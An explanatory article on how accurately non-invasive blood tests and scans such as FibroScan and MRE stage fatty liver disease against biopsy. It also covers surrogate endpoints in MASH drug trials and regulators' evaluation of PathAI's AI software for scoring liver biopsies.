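Pavlides and colleagues also fixed some cut-offs in advance, taking them from earlier papers. *Aligned ELF and VCTE cut-offs facilitate risk staging in patients* notes that studies often derive new cut-offs optimized for their own patients. At the published cut-offs, the tests in LITMUS generally did worse than earlier papers had reported.

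The maximum time allowed between scan and biopsy may have changed. *Liver biopsy in the modern era* reports that the protocol set it at 100 days, not six months. This probably had little effect, because 82% of participants had their scan within 12 weeks of the biopsy.

### Results for fibrosis

The most accurate test for scarring was magnetic resonance elastography (MRE). Like FibroScan, it measures stiffness by sending vibrations through the liver, but it tracks them with an MRI scanner, so it can cover much more of the organ. The next most accurate was Agile 3+, which combines the FibroScan reading with age, sex, diabetes status and three routine blood results.

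The table gives the AUCs for eight of the tests. "At-risk MASH" means MASH with fibrosis of stage F2 or higher. An asterisk marks an AUC significantly above 0.80.

| Test | Advanced fibrosis | Cirrhosis | MASH | At-risk MASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRE | 0.91* | 0.91* | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Agile 3+ | 0.84* | 0.89* | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| FibroScan | 0.81 | 0.87* | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ADAPT (blood) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
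| ELF (blood) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| FIB-4 (blood) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| CK18-M65 (blood) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| NIS2+ (blood) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

MRE scored 0.91 for advanced fibrosis, about as high as a perfect test could score against a biopsy that is 90% sensitive and specific. Either the panel's biopsy readings were more accurate than that, or MRE shares some of biopsy's errors.

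MRE's lead over FibroScan is less certain than it looks in the table, because not everyone had every test. MRE results were available for 275 people and FibroScan results for 298. In the 157 people who had MRE, FibroScan, ELF and ADAPT, MRE beat both blood tests for advanced fibrosis, but its margin of error overlapped with FibroScan's. It is therefore still unclear how much a patient gains from the more expensive scan, though the overlap doesn't show that the two scans are equally good, especially since the same patients had both.

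Pavlides and colleagues describe the AUCs for ELF and ADAPT as similar to those from the second stage of LITMUS and from NIMBLE, an American study of blood tests for fatty liver disease. This overstates the similarity for ADAPT, whose AUC for advanced fibrosis was 0.76 in the imaging study. *Biomarkers for staging fibrosis and non-alcoholic steatohepatitis in non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* (Vali, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which reported the second stage, found an AUC of 0.85 in 966 patients. A spectrum effect probably explains part of the difference. F2 is the stage most easily confused with F3, and it accounted for 47% of the people without advanced fibrosis in the imaging study but only 29% in the second stage.

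### Claims that shrank

Some tests, including two MRI scores for fatty liver disease, did far worse in LITMUS than in the papers that introduced them. One of the scores, cTAG, combines an MRI signal with fasting glucose and the liver enzyme AST. The other, deMILI NASH-MRI, analyses patterns in the image.

| Test, for at-risk MASH | Earlier AUC | AUC in LITMUS |
|---|---|---|
| cTAG | 0.90 | 0.70 |
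| deMILI NASH-MRI | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| MAST | 0.93 and 0.80 | 0.78 |
| FAST | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| NIS2+ | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Chance in the LITMUS sample can't explain the fall in cTAG's AUC, because the margin of error runs from 0.63 to 0.78. AST, which is one part of cTAG, had an AUC of 0.69 by itself. The MRI scan and the glucose test therefore seem to have added almost nothing, although the two AUCs come from partly different patients.

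Pavlides and colleagues blame the design of the earlier studies. The cTAG study used retrospective data pooled from existing groups of patients, and the deMILI study was small and took place at a single centre. Neither used central pathologists. The first two reasons are convincing because a score fitted to a small or convenient group picks up chance features of that group, and researchers are more likely to publish a score that happened to do well.

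The lack of central pathologists is a less plausible cause. Careless reading of biopsies adds random error, which would normally lower a test's AUC. It could raise the AUC only if the pathologists knew the scan results, or if the researchers fitted the score to one pathologist's habits and then tested it on that pathologist's readings.

A fitted score's AUC doesn't always fall in new patients, and that of NIS2+ held up. MRE's AUC also held up, at 0.91 for advanced fibrosis in LITMUS and 0.92 in two earlier meta-analyses. MRE measures stiffness, a physical property, and has no weights to fit, so less can go wrong when researchers try it on new patients.

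### From the liver clinic to family practice

At the published cut-off of 10 kPa, FibroScan had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 74% for advanced fibrosis. About 47% of the patients in the liver clinics had the condition, which gives a positive predictive value of 71%.

If only 5% of 1,000 people had advanced fibrosis, as might be true in a family practice, FibroScan would correctly flag about 37 of the 50 cases but wrongly flag 247 of the 950 others. The positive predictive value would drop to 13%. A reading below 10 kPa would be much more reliable, because 98% of the people with such a reading would not have advanced fibrosis.

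The same arithmetic gives these results for other tests in the study:

| Test and published cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value at 47% | Positive predictive value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FibroScan, 10 kPa | 73% | 74% | 71% | 13% |
| Agile 3+, 0.679 | 65% | 84% | 78% | 18% |
| MRE, 3.5 kPa | 71% | 92% | 89% | 32% |
| Agile 4, 0.565 | 20% | 99% | 95% | 51% |

Agile 4 is related to Agile 3+ but was designed for cirrhosis, which is why it finds so few cases of advanced fibrosis. Its positive predictive value of 51% in family practice is also uncertain. The margin of error for its specificity extends down to 97%, and at that specificity the positive predictive value would be only 26%. When a disease is rare, a difference of two percentage points in specificity can halve the positive predictive value, and 357 patients are too few to estimate specificity that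 precisely.

These figures assume that accuracy stays the same in family practice, which it probably wouldn't. People without advanced fibrosis would mostly have healthier livers there than in a specialist clinic, so FibroScan should give fewer false positives. If its specificity rose to 90%, its positive predictive value would be 28% instead of 13%. But people with advanced fibrosis might have milder cases there, which are easier to miss. Accuracy can also vary with the patient's characteristics, as Younossi and colleagues found for FIB-4 in older people. *Precision in Liver Diagnosis* argues for different cut-offs in different groups.

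A test that can't replace biopsy may still be useful for choosing who should have one. Vali and colleagues looked for cut-offs that would help drug trials recruit people with at-risk MASH. Only 335 of their 966 patients qualified, so a trial that biopsied everyone would have done 631 biopsies on people it couldn't enrol. They estimated that a trial using SomaSignal, a protein test, would need only 338 biopsies and would find 232 eligible people, but would miss about 100 others. They chose the cut-offs to suit their own data, so the cut-offs may do worse elsewhere, and they say that other researchers should validate them.

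### The main study

The main LITMUS study, published in *The Lancet*, compared 30 markers and combinations of markers in 1,590 patients recruited by 37 centres between 2018 and 2023. These figures come from idw's *Internationale LITMUS-Studie vergleicht 30 Bluttests zur exakten Diagnose der Fettlebererkrankungen* (2026), a press release about Mainz university hospital's work. The imaging study drew its participants from the same cohort, so the main study doesn't independently confirm the imaging results.

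The larger sample seems to have allowed some tests to pass that had narrowly failed before. In the imaging study, ELF and ADAPT had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80 for cirrhosis, and neither passed. In the larger study, both passed for cirrhosis, according to Europa Press' *Dos estudios identifican las pruebas que pueden detectar la enfermedad hepática avanzada* (2026). A test can therefore fail a fixed minimum in one study and pass it in a larger one without becoming more accurate.

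Europa Press also reports that gamma-GT, a cheap, routine enzyme test, did better than FIB-4 as a first-line test. The researchers propose that, once other studies have validated this sequence, doctors start with gamma-GT and use ELF or FibroScan for people who need further assessment.

That validation needs to take place in family practice, both because prevalence is lower there and because the way patients were referred may have biased the main study. Vali and colleagues say that doctors had referred most of the patients in their earlier LITMUS study because of abnormal blood tests, such as a raised gamma-GT, or a bright liver on ultrasound. If doctors referred patients to the main study for the same reasons, it would have missed many people with advanced fibrosis but normal gamma-GT, and so would overstate gamma-GT's sensitivity.

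### The dispute over MASH

No test in the imaging study significantly exceeded 0.80 for MASH or at-risk MASH. Pavlides and colleagues think this is largely because of the biopsy. To count as MASH in their study, a biopsy had to score at least four points out of eight, with at least one point each for fat, inflammation and ballooning. Pathologists often disagree about inflammation and ballooning, and both can vary across the liver and change over time. The researchers write that the failure of every test "raises serious concerns about the validity of MASH as a target condition". They want drug developers and doctors to reconsider using MASH to judge trials and select patients for treatment.

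Of the 357 patients, 139 had a total of three or four points. For most of them, a one-point disagreement about a single feature would be enough to move them into or out of the MASH group.

The rival explanation is that the tests are poor at detecting inflammation. Quentin Anstee, who coordinates LITMUS and is a senior author of both studies, says something close to this in the Oxford announcement. He says that detecting active inflammation "remains more challenging" but that promising tests are becoming available. Vali and colleagues note that researchers had developed most of the markers in their study to find advanced fibrosis. Many of the same markers appear in the imaging study, and it isn't surprising that they did badly on a different task. The three tests that came closest to passing as tests for MASH were NIS2+, which Genfit designed to detect at-risk MASH; MAST, which combines MRI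 measurements with AST for the same purpose; and CK18-M65, which measures a protein that dying liver cells release.

The AUCs alone don't show which of these explanations is right. If the errors of NIS2+ and biopsy are unrelated, the AUC of 0.83 for NIS2+ in detecting MASH could come from a perfect test and a biopsy that is right about 83% of the time, or from a test with a true AUC of 0.83 and a biopsy that is always right.

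Comparing the two LITMUS stages gives the biopsy explanation some support, though neither team makes this argument. In the earlier stage, pathologists at each hospital read their own patients' biopsies, and CK18-M65 had an AUC of 0.70 for at-risk MASH. In the imaging study, two expert readers read each biopsy, and the test's AUC was 0.78. Better reading should raise the AUC if random reading errors had been lowering it. But this evidence is weak, because the patients also differed and the margins of error overlap slightly.

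Europa Press reports that in the main study, SOMAScan, a panel that measures many blood proteins at once, met the preset standard for at-risk MASH. Biopsy errors therefore can't have made the standard impossible to meet, at least in the larger group. However, SomaLogic, the panel's developer, built its earlier SomaSignal tests by fitting protein levels to biopsy results for fat, inflammation, ballooning and fibrosis. If the panel in the main study works the same way, it may share some of biopsy's systematic errors, which would raise its AUC.

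Both explanations are probably partly right, but Pavlides and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their data allow. Poor agreement between tests and biopsy suggests that one or both measure MASH badly, but it doesn't show that MASH is the wrong thing to measure. To find that out, researchers have to follow patients for years and see whether those with MASH fare worse than those without it at the same fibrosis stage.

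## From biopsy to patient outcomes and drug trials

Joszt and Younossi (2026), in *MASH Fibrosis, Not Resolution, Predicts Mortality*, report that MASH doesn't predict death after adjustment for fibrosis stage. This weakens the case for treating MASH as a target in itself, but it doesn't settle the matter. If inflammation causes scarring, adjusting for scarring hides the main way MASH does harm. A patient with MASH at F1 may be no more likely to die soon than others at F1, but more likely to reach F3.

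Researchers can also use patient outcomes to avoid treating biopsy's errors as the truth. They can test whether a proxy or biopsy better predicts liver failure, liver cancer and death, rather than how well the proxy agrees with biopsy. Biopsy is then one of the tests being compared, so a proxy can turn out to be the better predictor.

### Biopsy and its rivals as predictors

Mózes, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of non-invasive tests and histology for the prediction of clinical outcomes*, pooled the individual records of 2,518 people with fatty liver disease from 25 studies. Everyone had had a biopsy and a FibroScan reading within six months of each other. Over a median follow-up of 57 months, only 145 people (5.8%) died from any cause, developed liver cancer or complications of cirrhosis, or had a liver transplant.

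The table shows the share of people who had an event, by their test result at the start. The cut-offs came from earlier papers.

| Test and bands | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (F0 to F2, F3, F4) | 2.3% | 6.8% | 22.9% |
| FibroScan (below 10 kPa, 10 to 20, 20 or more) | 2.2% | 7.1% | 21.9% |
| FIB-4 (below 1.3, 1.3 to 2.67, above 2.67) | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.8% |

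For prediction, the AUC is the chance that someone who has an event within five years had a worse result at the start than someone who doesn't. It was 0.72 for biopsy and 0.76 for stiffness. FIB-4 was available for fewer people, and among them FIB-4 and biopsy both had an AUC of 0.74.

These AUCs are lower than the 0.9 or so that stiffness can reach against biopsy because predicting events is harder than measuring existing scarring. More than three-quarters of the people with cirrhosis on biopsy had no event during the study, so their high stage counts as an error in the AUC. Even a perfect measurement of scarring would have this problem, because scarring alone doesn't determine who falls ill within five years.

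The differences between the tests weren't statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the tests are equally good. Biopsy's AUC could plausibly be anything from 0.62 to 0.81. The five-year results for particular cut-offs depend on just 51 people who had events. Before their events, 17 of them had cirrhosis on biopsy and 15 had a stiffness of 20 kPa or more.

Biopsy may have been at a disadvantage because the samples weren't read centrally. Knowing the test results could also have influenced which events doctors found, since a doctor who knows that a patient has cirrhosis may look harder for its complications. In 20 of the 25 studies, the risk of bias was high or unclear because the investigators weren't blind to the results or took the outcomes from medical notes.

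When the reference includes death from any cause, a proxy can also score better by picking up things other than scarring. Of the 145 people with events, 31 died from causes unrelated to the liver. FIB-4 includes age, which predicts death from almost anything, and heart failure both stiffens the liver and shortens life. Age and heart failure cause errors when a test is compared with biopsy, but here they can improve its AUC.

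*Head-to-head comparison between vibration-controlled transient elastography and histology* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of this problem by counting only liver failure, liver transplants and deaths from liver disease. It followed 3,532 people for a median of 56.6 months, and 126 (3.6%) had one of these outcomes. The five-year AUC was 0.870 for stiffness and 0.869 for biopsy. Both figures are higher than in the pooled data, probably in part because the study didn't count deaths from other causes.

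Zhang's study is only a partly independent confirmation. Several investigators contributed data to both projects, so some patients may appear in both. Céline Fournier-Poizat, an employee of Echosens, which makes FibroScan, co-wrote both papers. Zhang's study was also retrospective, as NEJM Clinician notes. Even so, there is now fairly strong evidence that one stiffness reading predicts liver failure about as well as one biopsy.

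### The cost of waiting for outcomes

Among the 1,022 people in Mózes and colleagues' data who were at F2 or F3, the stages that current MASH drugs treat, 49 had an event, or about 1% a year. If a new drug cut this risk by 30%, the usual sample-size formula gives about 250 events for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. That would mean following about 6,000 people for five years. The true event rate may be higher, because medical notes miss some complications, but the trial would still be very large and slow.

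Drug companies can get more events by also counting progression to cirrhosis. But they currently diagnose cirrhosis by biopsy, according to *Drug development in non-cirrhotic MASH based on non-invasive tests*, a set of slides that the Hub for Regulatory Science at Berkeley produced in 2024. So the outcome that was supposed to replace biopsy as the reference depends partly on it.

It is also hard to keep people on a placebo for years once they can get the drug from their own doctor. The slides give the example of the COBALT trial, in which patients didn't stay in the placebo group.

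Treatment can make a good predictor look worse. Suppose that, without treatment, liver failure would develop in 200 of 1,000 people with high stiffness readings and 20 of 1,000 people with low readings. The high readings pick out 200 of the 220 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. If doctors treat everyone with a high reading and halve their risk, the high readings pick out only 100 of 120 cases, or 83%, because treatment has prevented half of the cases the test correctly predicted. Mózes and colleagues think treatment is unlikely to have affected their results much, because no drug was approved for the disease at the time, which won't be the case for future studies.

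### Why prediction isn't enough for a drug trial

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that regulators accept in a drug trial in place of the outcome patients care about. Laurent Castera, one of Zhang's co-authors, says in AASLD's *Noninvasive Liver Test Performs as Well as Biopsy in Predicting Liver Outcomes* that the study shows stiffness can be "a viable alternative endpoint in clinical trials". The comparison doesn't show this, because it tested whether people with stiffer livers at the start had more liver failure later, not whether a drug that lowers stiffness prevents liver failure.

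A FIB-4 score can be a good predictor of a patient's future even if a later change in the score is a poor measure of a drug's effect on scarring. The 60-year-old in the earlier example had an AST of 45, an ALT of 50 and a FIB-4 of 1.91. If a drug halved both enzymes by reducing inflammation, FIB-4 would drop to 1.35 even if none of the scar had gone.

The slides list what a proxy needs before it can serve as a surrogate for patient outcomes in treatment trials. It should measure something involved in the disease, such as stiffness or the build-up of scar tissue. Researchers have to establish how much it varies without treatment, and how large a change, over what period, is associated with fewer liver events. The best evidence would come from many randomized trials that measured both the proxy and the outcomes. If the drugs that lowered stiffness most also prevented the most liver failure,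 stiffness would be a good surrogate. But getting this evidence would require the long trials that a surrogate is meant to spare companies from running.

Even a surrogate that tracks scarring well can mislead if a drug affects patients in some other way. A drug could lower liver stiffness but increase deaths by damaging the heart.

The clearest MASH example in the slides is obeticholic acid. In a trial analysis of 931 patients, the drug lowered AST, ALT, FIB-4, ELF and stiffness more than placebo did. But changes in these markers poorly distinguished patients whose scarring had improved on biopsy after 18 months from those whose scarring hadn't, with AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.62. A patient's FIB-4 could therefore fall without a matching improvement in scarring, or the reverse. These results don't prove that the drug left scarring unchanged in the group as a whole.

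Biopsy error could explain much of the mismatch. In the EMMINENCE trial, pathologists judging a similar improvement agreed with a kappa of only 0.366. If their errors were unrelated and didn't change the overall share of patients who seemed to improve, the factor PPV + NPV − 1 in the earlier AUC formula would equal the square root of kappa, or about 0.60. Even a perfect marker would then reach an AUC of only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80. Errors in needle placement would lower this further, by an unknown amount.

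Timing may matter too, because liver enzymes can fall within weeks while scar may take much longer to shrink. Brooks reports that in two trials of another drug, efruxifermin, some patients' scarring did not show improvement until week 96. Some of those late improvements could also be biopsy error.

Results for other drugs are more encouraging. *Beyond Diagnosis, Towards Treatment Effect* (Thiele, 2026) reports that in a trial of resmetirom, early changes in ALT, in stiffness measured by MRI and in the blood marker PRO-C3 correlated with improvement on biopsy at 52 weeks. POCN's *Liver Stiffness and Risk of Liver-related Events* also links changes in stiffness to outcomes. It summarizes a study of 1,403 people in which 16% of those whose stiffness rose to 10 kPa or more had liver events, against 4% in the comparison group. But worsening disease could cause both the rise in stiffness and the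 events, so the study doesn't show that lowering stiffness with a drug would help.

A correlation with biopsy isn't enough either. Sutter (2023), in *NASH Drug Development*, reports that an FDA official cautioned against building a surrogate on a surrogate. Even if the change in stiffness has a correlation of 0.6 with the change on biopsy, and the change on biopsy has a correlation of 0.6 with patients' later health, the correlation between the change in stiffness and later health could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

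### FibroScan's application to the FDA

The FDA accepts two biopsy results as surrogates in MASH trials. One is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage without worsening of MASH, and the other is the disappearance of MASH without worsening of fibrosis. Both are only "reasonably likely" surrogates, meaning the FDA expects them to predict a benefit but doesn't consider this proven. A company can use such a surrogate to win accelerated approval but must then confirm that patients benefit.

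Confirmation matters because surrogate endpoints can fail. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 and withdrew it in 2023 after a larger trial found no benefit. An FDA workshop on surrogate endpoints included talks on both Makena and MASH.

In August 2025 the FDA accepted a letter of intent to qualify liver stiffness, measured by FibroScan, as a reasonably likely surrogate endpoint. The proposed use is in trials of adults with MASH and moderate-to-advanced fibrosis but no cirrhosis. Echosens submitted the letter with support from Eli Lilly, Boehringer Ingelheim and Novo Nordisk, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA considers noninvasive liver endpoint for clinical trials*.

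Acceptance of the letter is the first of three steps, and it doesn't qualify the test. Echosens must next agree with the FDA on a plan for the data it will need, then submit the full evidence. If the FDA qualified stiffness, companies could use it for that purpose without making the case again for each drug.

No later step appears to have been announced by early December 2026. In a November interview, *MASH Follow-Up Gaps Start With Low Recognition* (Loomba, 2026), the interviewer still called biopsy the regulatory standard for drug approval. The Berkeley slides, which predate the letter, gave possible dates for three routes to acceptance of noninvasive tests, the latest being 2032 to 2034.

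### A fall of 30%

If doctors or regulators use stiffness to judge treatment, they need to know how large a drop is meaningful. A panel of 23 specialists addressed this in *Expert Delphi Consensus on Surrogate Endpoints for Treatment Assessment* (2025). In a Delphi study, experts answer a series of questionnaires, and the organizers look for agreement. This study had two rounds and defined consensus as 75% agreement.

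The panel agreed that a fall in stiffness of at least 30%, measured by FibroScan or MRI, is a meaningful sign of response to treatment and is reasonably likely to bring long-term benefit. For a patient at 12 kPa, that means a fall to 8.4 kPa or below. This threshold is based on expert opinion and has not been tested against deaths in a randomized trial.

A 30% fall in one patient can also have causes other than the drug. Switching to FibroScan's larger probe lowers the reading by a median of 1.4 kPa, more than a third of the fall that this patient would need. High readings also tend to come down without treatment. In a community screening study of 4,538 people described by Thiele, 251 had a stiffness of 8 kPa or more, but only 38% of those 251 still had a raised reading at the repeat visit, after a median of 4.3 years. A trial can use a placebo group to separate such falls from the drug's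 effect, but a doctor monitoring one patient has no such comparison.

The panel preferred noninvasive tests for ordinary care but considered the two biopsy endpoints appropriate for regulators. According to AGA's *Delphi panel backs liver stiffness measures for monitoring MASH therapy*, 77% of the experts agreed in the first round that the biopsy measures were still important indicators of a treatment's effectiveness. On a panel this small, one changed vote would have put that result below 75%. The panel also supported biopsy in drug approval mostly because current guidelines require it, so its support is weak evidence that the guidelines should require it.

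### The case for keeping biopsy in trials

Random errors in biopsy do less harm in a trial than errors that a drug causes in a proxy measurement. If pathologists don't know who received the drug, their random errors affect both groups alike. These errors make a benefit harder to detect, but a larger trial can compensate. If a drug lowers liver stiffness by reducing inflammation, the bias affects only the treated group, and enrolling more patients makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. A drug could also bias biopsy results, for example by clearing fat from the liver and changing how easily a pathologist sees scar.

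Biopsies also help explain why stiffness has changed. If stiffness falls but scarring doesn't, researchers have reason to suspect that the drug has mainly reduced inflammation. Stopping biopsies now would also make new drugs harder to compare with those already approved on biopsy results.

However, many patients don't want repeated biopsies, and trials that require them may enrol people unlike the patients doctors treat. A related problem arose with the drug resmetirom, whose trial used biopsy to select patients and judge results, whereas doctors would use noninvasive tests. This difference was one of the uncertainties that led NICE, in draft guidance for the British health service, to recommend against using the drug.

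For now, it seems better to keep biopsy in trials of drugs that work in new ways, because nobody knows in advance how such a drug will affect stiffness. Trials that also measure stiffness and follow patients afterwards would provide the evidence needed to replace biopsy later. Companies can reduce errors in reading biopsies by using several pathologists or software that regulators have qualified for the task.

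## An AI reader of biopsies checked against pathologists

PathAI, a company in Boston, makes software that scores liver biopsies for MASH trials. It first called the software AIM-NASH and renamed it AIM-MASH AI Assist when the name of the disease changed (PathAI, 2025). The software resembles an automated grader in AI evaluation because it produces a score that an expert would otherwise have to give, though this comparison is an inference. Drug regulators in Europe and the US have examined how well it works. Most of the evidence is in the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025).

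### From slide to score

The software uses scans of two stained slides from each biopsy. One stain shows fat, inflammation and ballooning, and the other shows scar. To build the software, PathAI had 76 pathologists mark 116,346 examples of these and other features on slides, mostly from earlier drug trials. It then trained neural networks on these examples to label each pixel of a scan, for instance as fat, scar or a flaw in the image.

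A second set of networks converts the labelled image into scores, using both the amount of each feature and how the features are arranged. PathAI trained these networks on scores that ten liver pathologists had given to whole slides. The networks produce a number on a continuous scale, which the software converts to a grade. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024), for example, a continuous fat score from 1 to 2 becomes grade 1.

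Because pathologists draw the lines between grades in different places, the model includes an adjustment for each of the ten. If one pathologist tends to stage half a step higher than the others, the model learns to add half a step when predicting that pathologist's scores. The software leaves out these adjustments on new slides, so its score estimates what a typical pathologist in the group would give.

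### The software and single pathologists against a panel

In the main validation study, the kappa between the software and a panel of pathologists was 0.64 for fibrosis. That looks mediocre partly because the panel itself makes errors. PathAI also compared single pathologists with the panel to find out how much agreement was achievable, and their kappa was 0.65.

The study used 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs. A panel of expert pathologists set the reference standard. Two scored each biopsy, and a third settled any disagreement. Eight other readers scored biopsies without the software, with at least three assigned to each biopsy. Six pathologists reviewed the software's scores, and each biopsy had one reviewer. The table shows agreement with the panel, measured by weighted kappa.

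| Feature | Single pathologists | Software alone | Pathologist using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

PathAI had decided in advance that the software would pass if its kappa was no more than 0.1 below that of single pathologists, after allowing for chance. It passed on all four features and was significantly better than single pathologists on inflammation and ballooning. PathAI justified the margin partly by noting that kappas between pairs of expert pathologists varied by about that much. The margin is lenient for inflammation, though. Single pathologists reached a kappa of only 0.30, so software with a true kappa just above 0.2 could in principle have passed.

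The software's advantage on ballooning is convincing, because it was about as large in an earlier validation study of 607 biopsies. Its advantage on inflammation is less certain, because in the earlier study the software had a kappa of 0.41 and single pathologists had 0.40. In the main study, the software did no better, but the single pathologists did much worse. PathAI attributes this to a larger and more varied set of biopsies, but harder biopsies would probably have lowered the software's kappa too. The choice of pathologists may explain some of the difference.

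For fibrosis, the feature most closely tied to patients' outcomes, the software agreed with the panel no better than a single pathologist did. Matching a single pathologist may be a low standard, since the research network that designed the scoring system had reported closer agreement between its own readers. But the network's results come from different biopsies, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

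Comparing the software with single pathologists is also the wrong way to judge whether it can replace a panel. Many trials already use panels, and the software, working with one pathologist, is meant to replace them. A panel should be more accurate than its members. If three readers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are unrelated, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. Software that was right 74% of the time would be more accurate than each reader but less accurate than the panel.

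The EMA raised this problem, and PathAI responded by combining the single pathologists' scores into a second panel. The software-assisted scores agreed with the reference panel slightly less than the second panel did, but the difference was within 0.1 for every feature. Replacing a panel with the software and one pathologist may therefore reduce accuracy slightly.

### Where the software did worse

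The software was trained on few examples of mild disease. Only 59 of the 1,292 slides used to train its fibrosis scoring were at F0. In the main study, its kappa for separating F0 and F1 from higher stages was 0.50 with a pathologist's review, compared with 0.54 for single pathologists. The margin of error included a difference as large as 0.13, so the software with review missed the 0.1 standard on this secondary measure. In the earlier study, the unassisted software did better than single pathologists at the same task, 0.66 to 0.57, so the weakness may not be consistent.

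The main study also found that the software placed patients at F2 or F3, the stages that many MASH trials recruit, more often than single pathologists did. It correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients whom the panel placed at those stages, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the others. If a trial screened 1,000 people and half were at F2 or F3, using the software instead of a single pathologist would identify about 46 more eligible patients and admit about 43 more ineligible ones. Much of this difference resembles the effect of moving a cut-off. An overall kappa can't show such a shift, which is why EMA asked for the two kinds of error separately.

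The software can also colour the features it finds so that a pathologist can check them. Three pathologists judged these coloured areas in 160 small frames for each feature. The success rate for detecting ballooning was 87%, but this failed the preset standard because the margin of error extended below the required 85%. One pathologist put the rate at 72%, while the other two put it at 94% and 96%. All three saw ballooning in only 55% of the frames in which at least one did, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the software.

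### Repeatability is not accuracy

Iyer and colleagues ran the software ten times on each image and got identical scores every time. This shows that the software is repeatable but not that it is accurate, since a program that scored every liver F2 would be just as repeatable. Rerunning the software on the same image is also the easiest test of repeatability, because the image never changes.

PathAI made the test harder by rescanning about 145 slides. The table shows how often two scans of the same slide received the same score and how often two pathologists agreed.

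| Feature | Same site, different days | Different sites and scanners | Two pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Fibrosis | 93% | 87% | 62% |

The target was agreement above 85% by more than chance would explain. The software met it for every feature when the site stayed the same, but only for ballooning when the site changed. It was still much more consistent than two different pathologists. A fairer comparison is with one pathologist rereading the same slide, where the EMA cites published agreement of 72% on fibrosis.

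The remaining inconsistency could matter in a drug trial. When the same slide was scanned at two different sites, the AI assigned the scans different fibrosis stages 13% of the time. If half of those differences were downward, a trial that scanned each patient's first biopsy at one site and the second at another would record an improvement in about 6% or 7% of patients whose tissue hadn't changed. The errors would affect the drug and placebo groups alike, and scanning every slide at one site would remove many of them.

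### What the regulators qualified

EMA's medicines committee adopted its opinion in February 2025. The opinion covers phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, where the software may help decide who can enrol and whether their biopsies have improved. It doesn't cover ordinary patient care. The software is "an aid to a single central pathologist", who must confirm that the sample is good enough to score, look for anything else of note, and accept or reject the software's score for each of the four features. The slides must be scanned on an Aperio AT2.

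The qualification also applies only to the locked version of the software. Drug companies must document even minor changes to the software when they apply for approval of a drug tested with it, and major changes might require a new qualification. EMA warns that performance can deteriorate even if nobody changes the software, for example because laboratories adopt different procedures.

The US FDA (2025) announced on 8 December that it had qualified the software to help pathologists assess MASH in clinical trials, its first qualification of an AI tool for drug development. Pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation and must review both the slide and the software's output before accepting or rejecting the scores. The agency based its decision on evidence that pathologists using the software agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. EMA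 went further and found the software superior on two features. Neither agency changed the status of biopsy results as surrogate endpoints.

Pathologists have limited power to reject the software's score. In the procedure that EMA reviewed, a pathologist who differs from the software by one point still accepts its score, and only a difference of two or more points sends the biopsy to a second pathologist. In the main study, pathologists differed from the software by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in less than 2%. A one-stage change in fibrosis can decide whether a patient counts as a treatment success, so this check can miss errors that affect a trial's result. But letting pathologists overrule the software on every one-point difference would bring back much of the disagreement that it is supposed to remove.

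The rule also helps explain why pathologists using the software agreed so closely with each other. On a small set of slides that several of them reviewed, their kappas for fibrosis ranged from 0.91 to 1, compared with 0.09 to 0.74 for pathologists working without it. Those who accepted the software's score recorded the same number, so their agreement isn't evidence that they judged the tissue the same way.

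### What better reading can repair

More consistent reading should make a drug's real effect easier to detect. PathAI and drug companies have tested this by rescoring finished trials with the software alone, and the results are mixed. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the benefit was statistically significant only with the software's scores. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the benefit was significant with both the software's scores and those of the trial's pathologist, but the evidence for a fall in overall disease activity was stronger with the pathologist's (P = 0.004) than with the software's (P = 0.03).

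A method that finds more responders among treated patients isn't necessarily more sensitive, because it may also find more in the placebo group. In a trial of two drugs in combination, Iyer and colleagues found that fibrosis improved in 27% of treated patients according to the software and 19% according to the trial's pathologist. But the odds ratio for treatment versus placebo was 2.2 with either method, and neither result was statistically significant.

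If the needle misses the scarred part of the liver, neither a pathologist nor software can correct for it, and the software would give the same wrong stage every time it read that sample. By the earlier rough calculation for significant fibrosis in hepatitis C, perfect reading would raise biopsy's accuracy from about 87% to 95%, and needle placement would cause the remaining errors. At 40% prevalence, this would raise the highest AUC that a perfect blood test or scan could reach against biopsy from 0.86 to 0.95. PathAI's software can't deliver all of that gain because its fibrosis scores are no closer to the panel's than a single pathologist's are. In fatty liver disease, where paired samples can differ more often, needle placement may account for a larger share of the errors.

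### Errors that pathologists share

Pathologists supplied both the software's training examples and the reference standard for testing it. The adjustments for individual pathologists can remove only the differences between them. If one reads half a stage high and another half a stage low, the model can learn to correct for both. But if all ten read half a stage low, the shared error can't be detected from their scores, and a panel with the same habit would count the software's low scores as correct.

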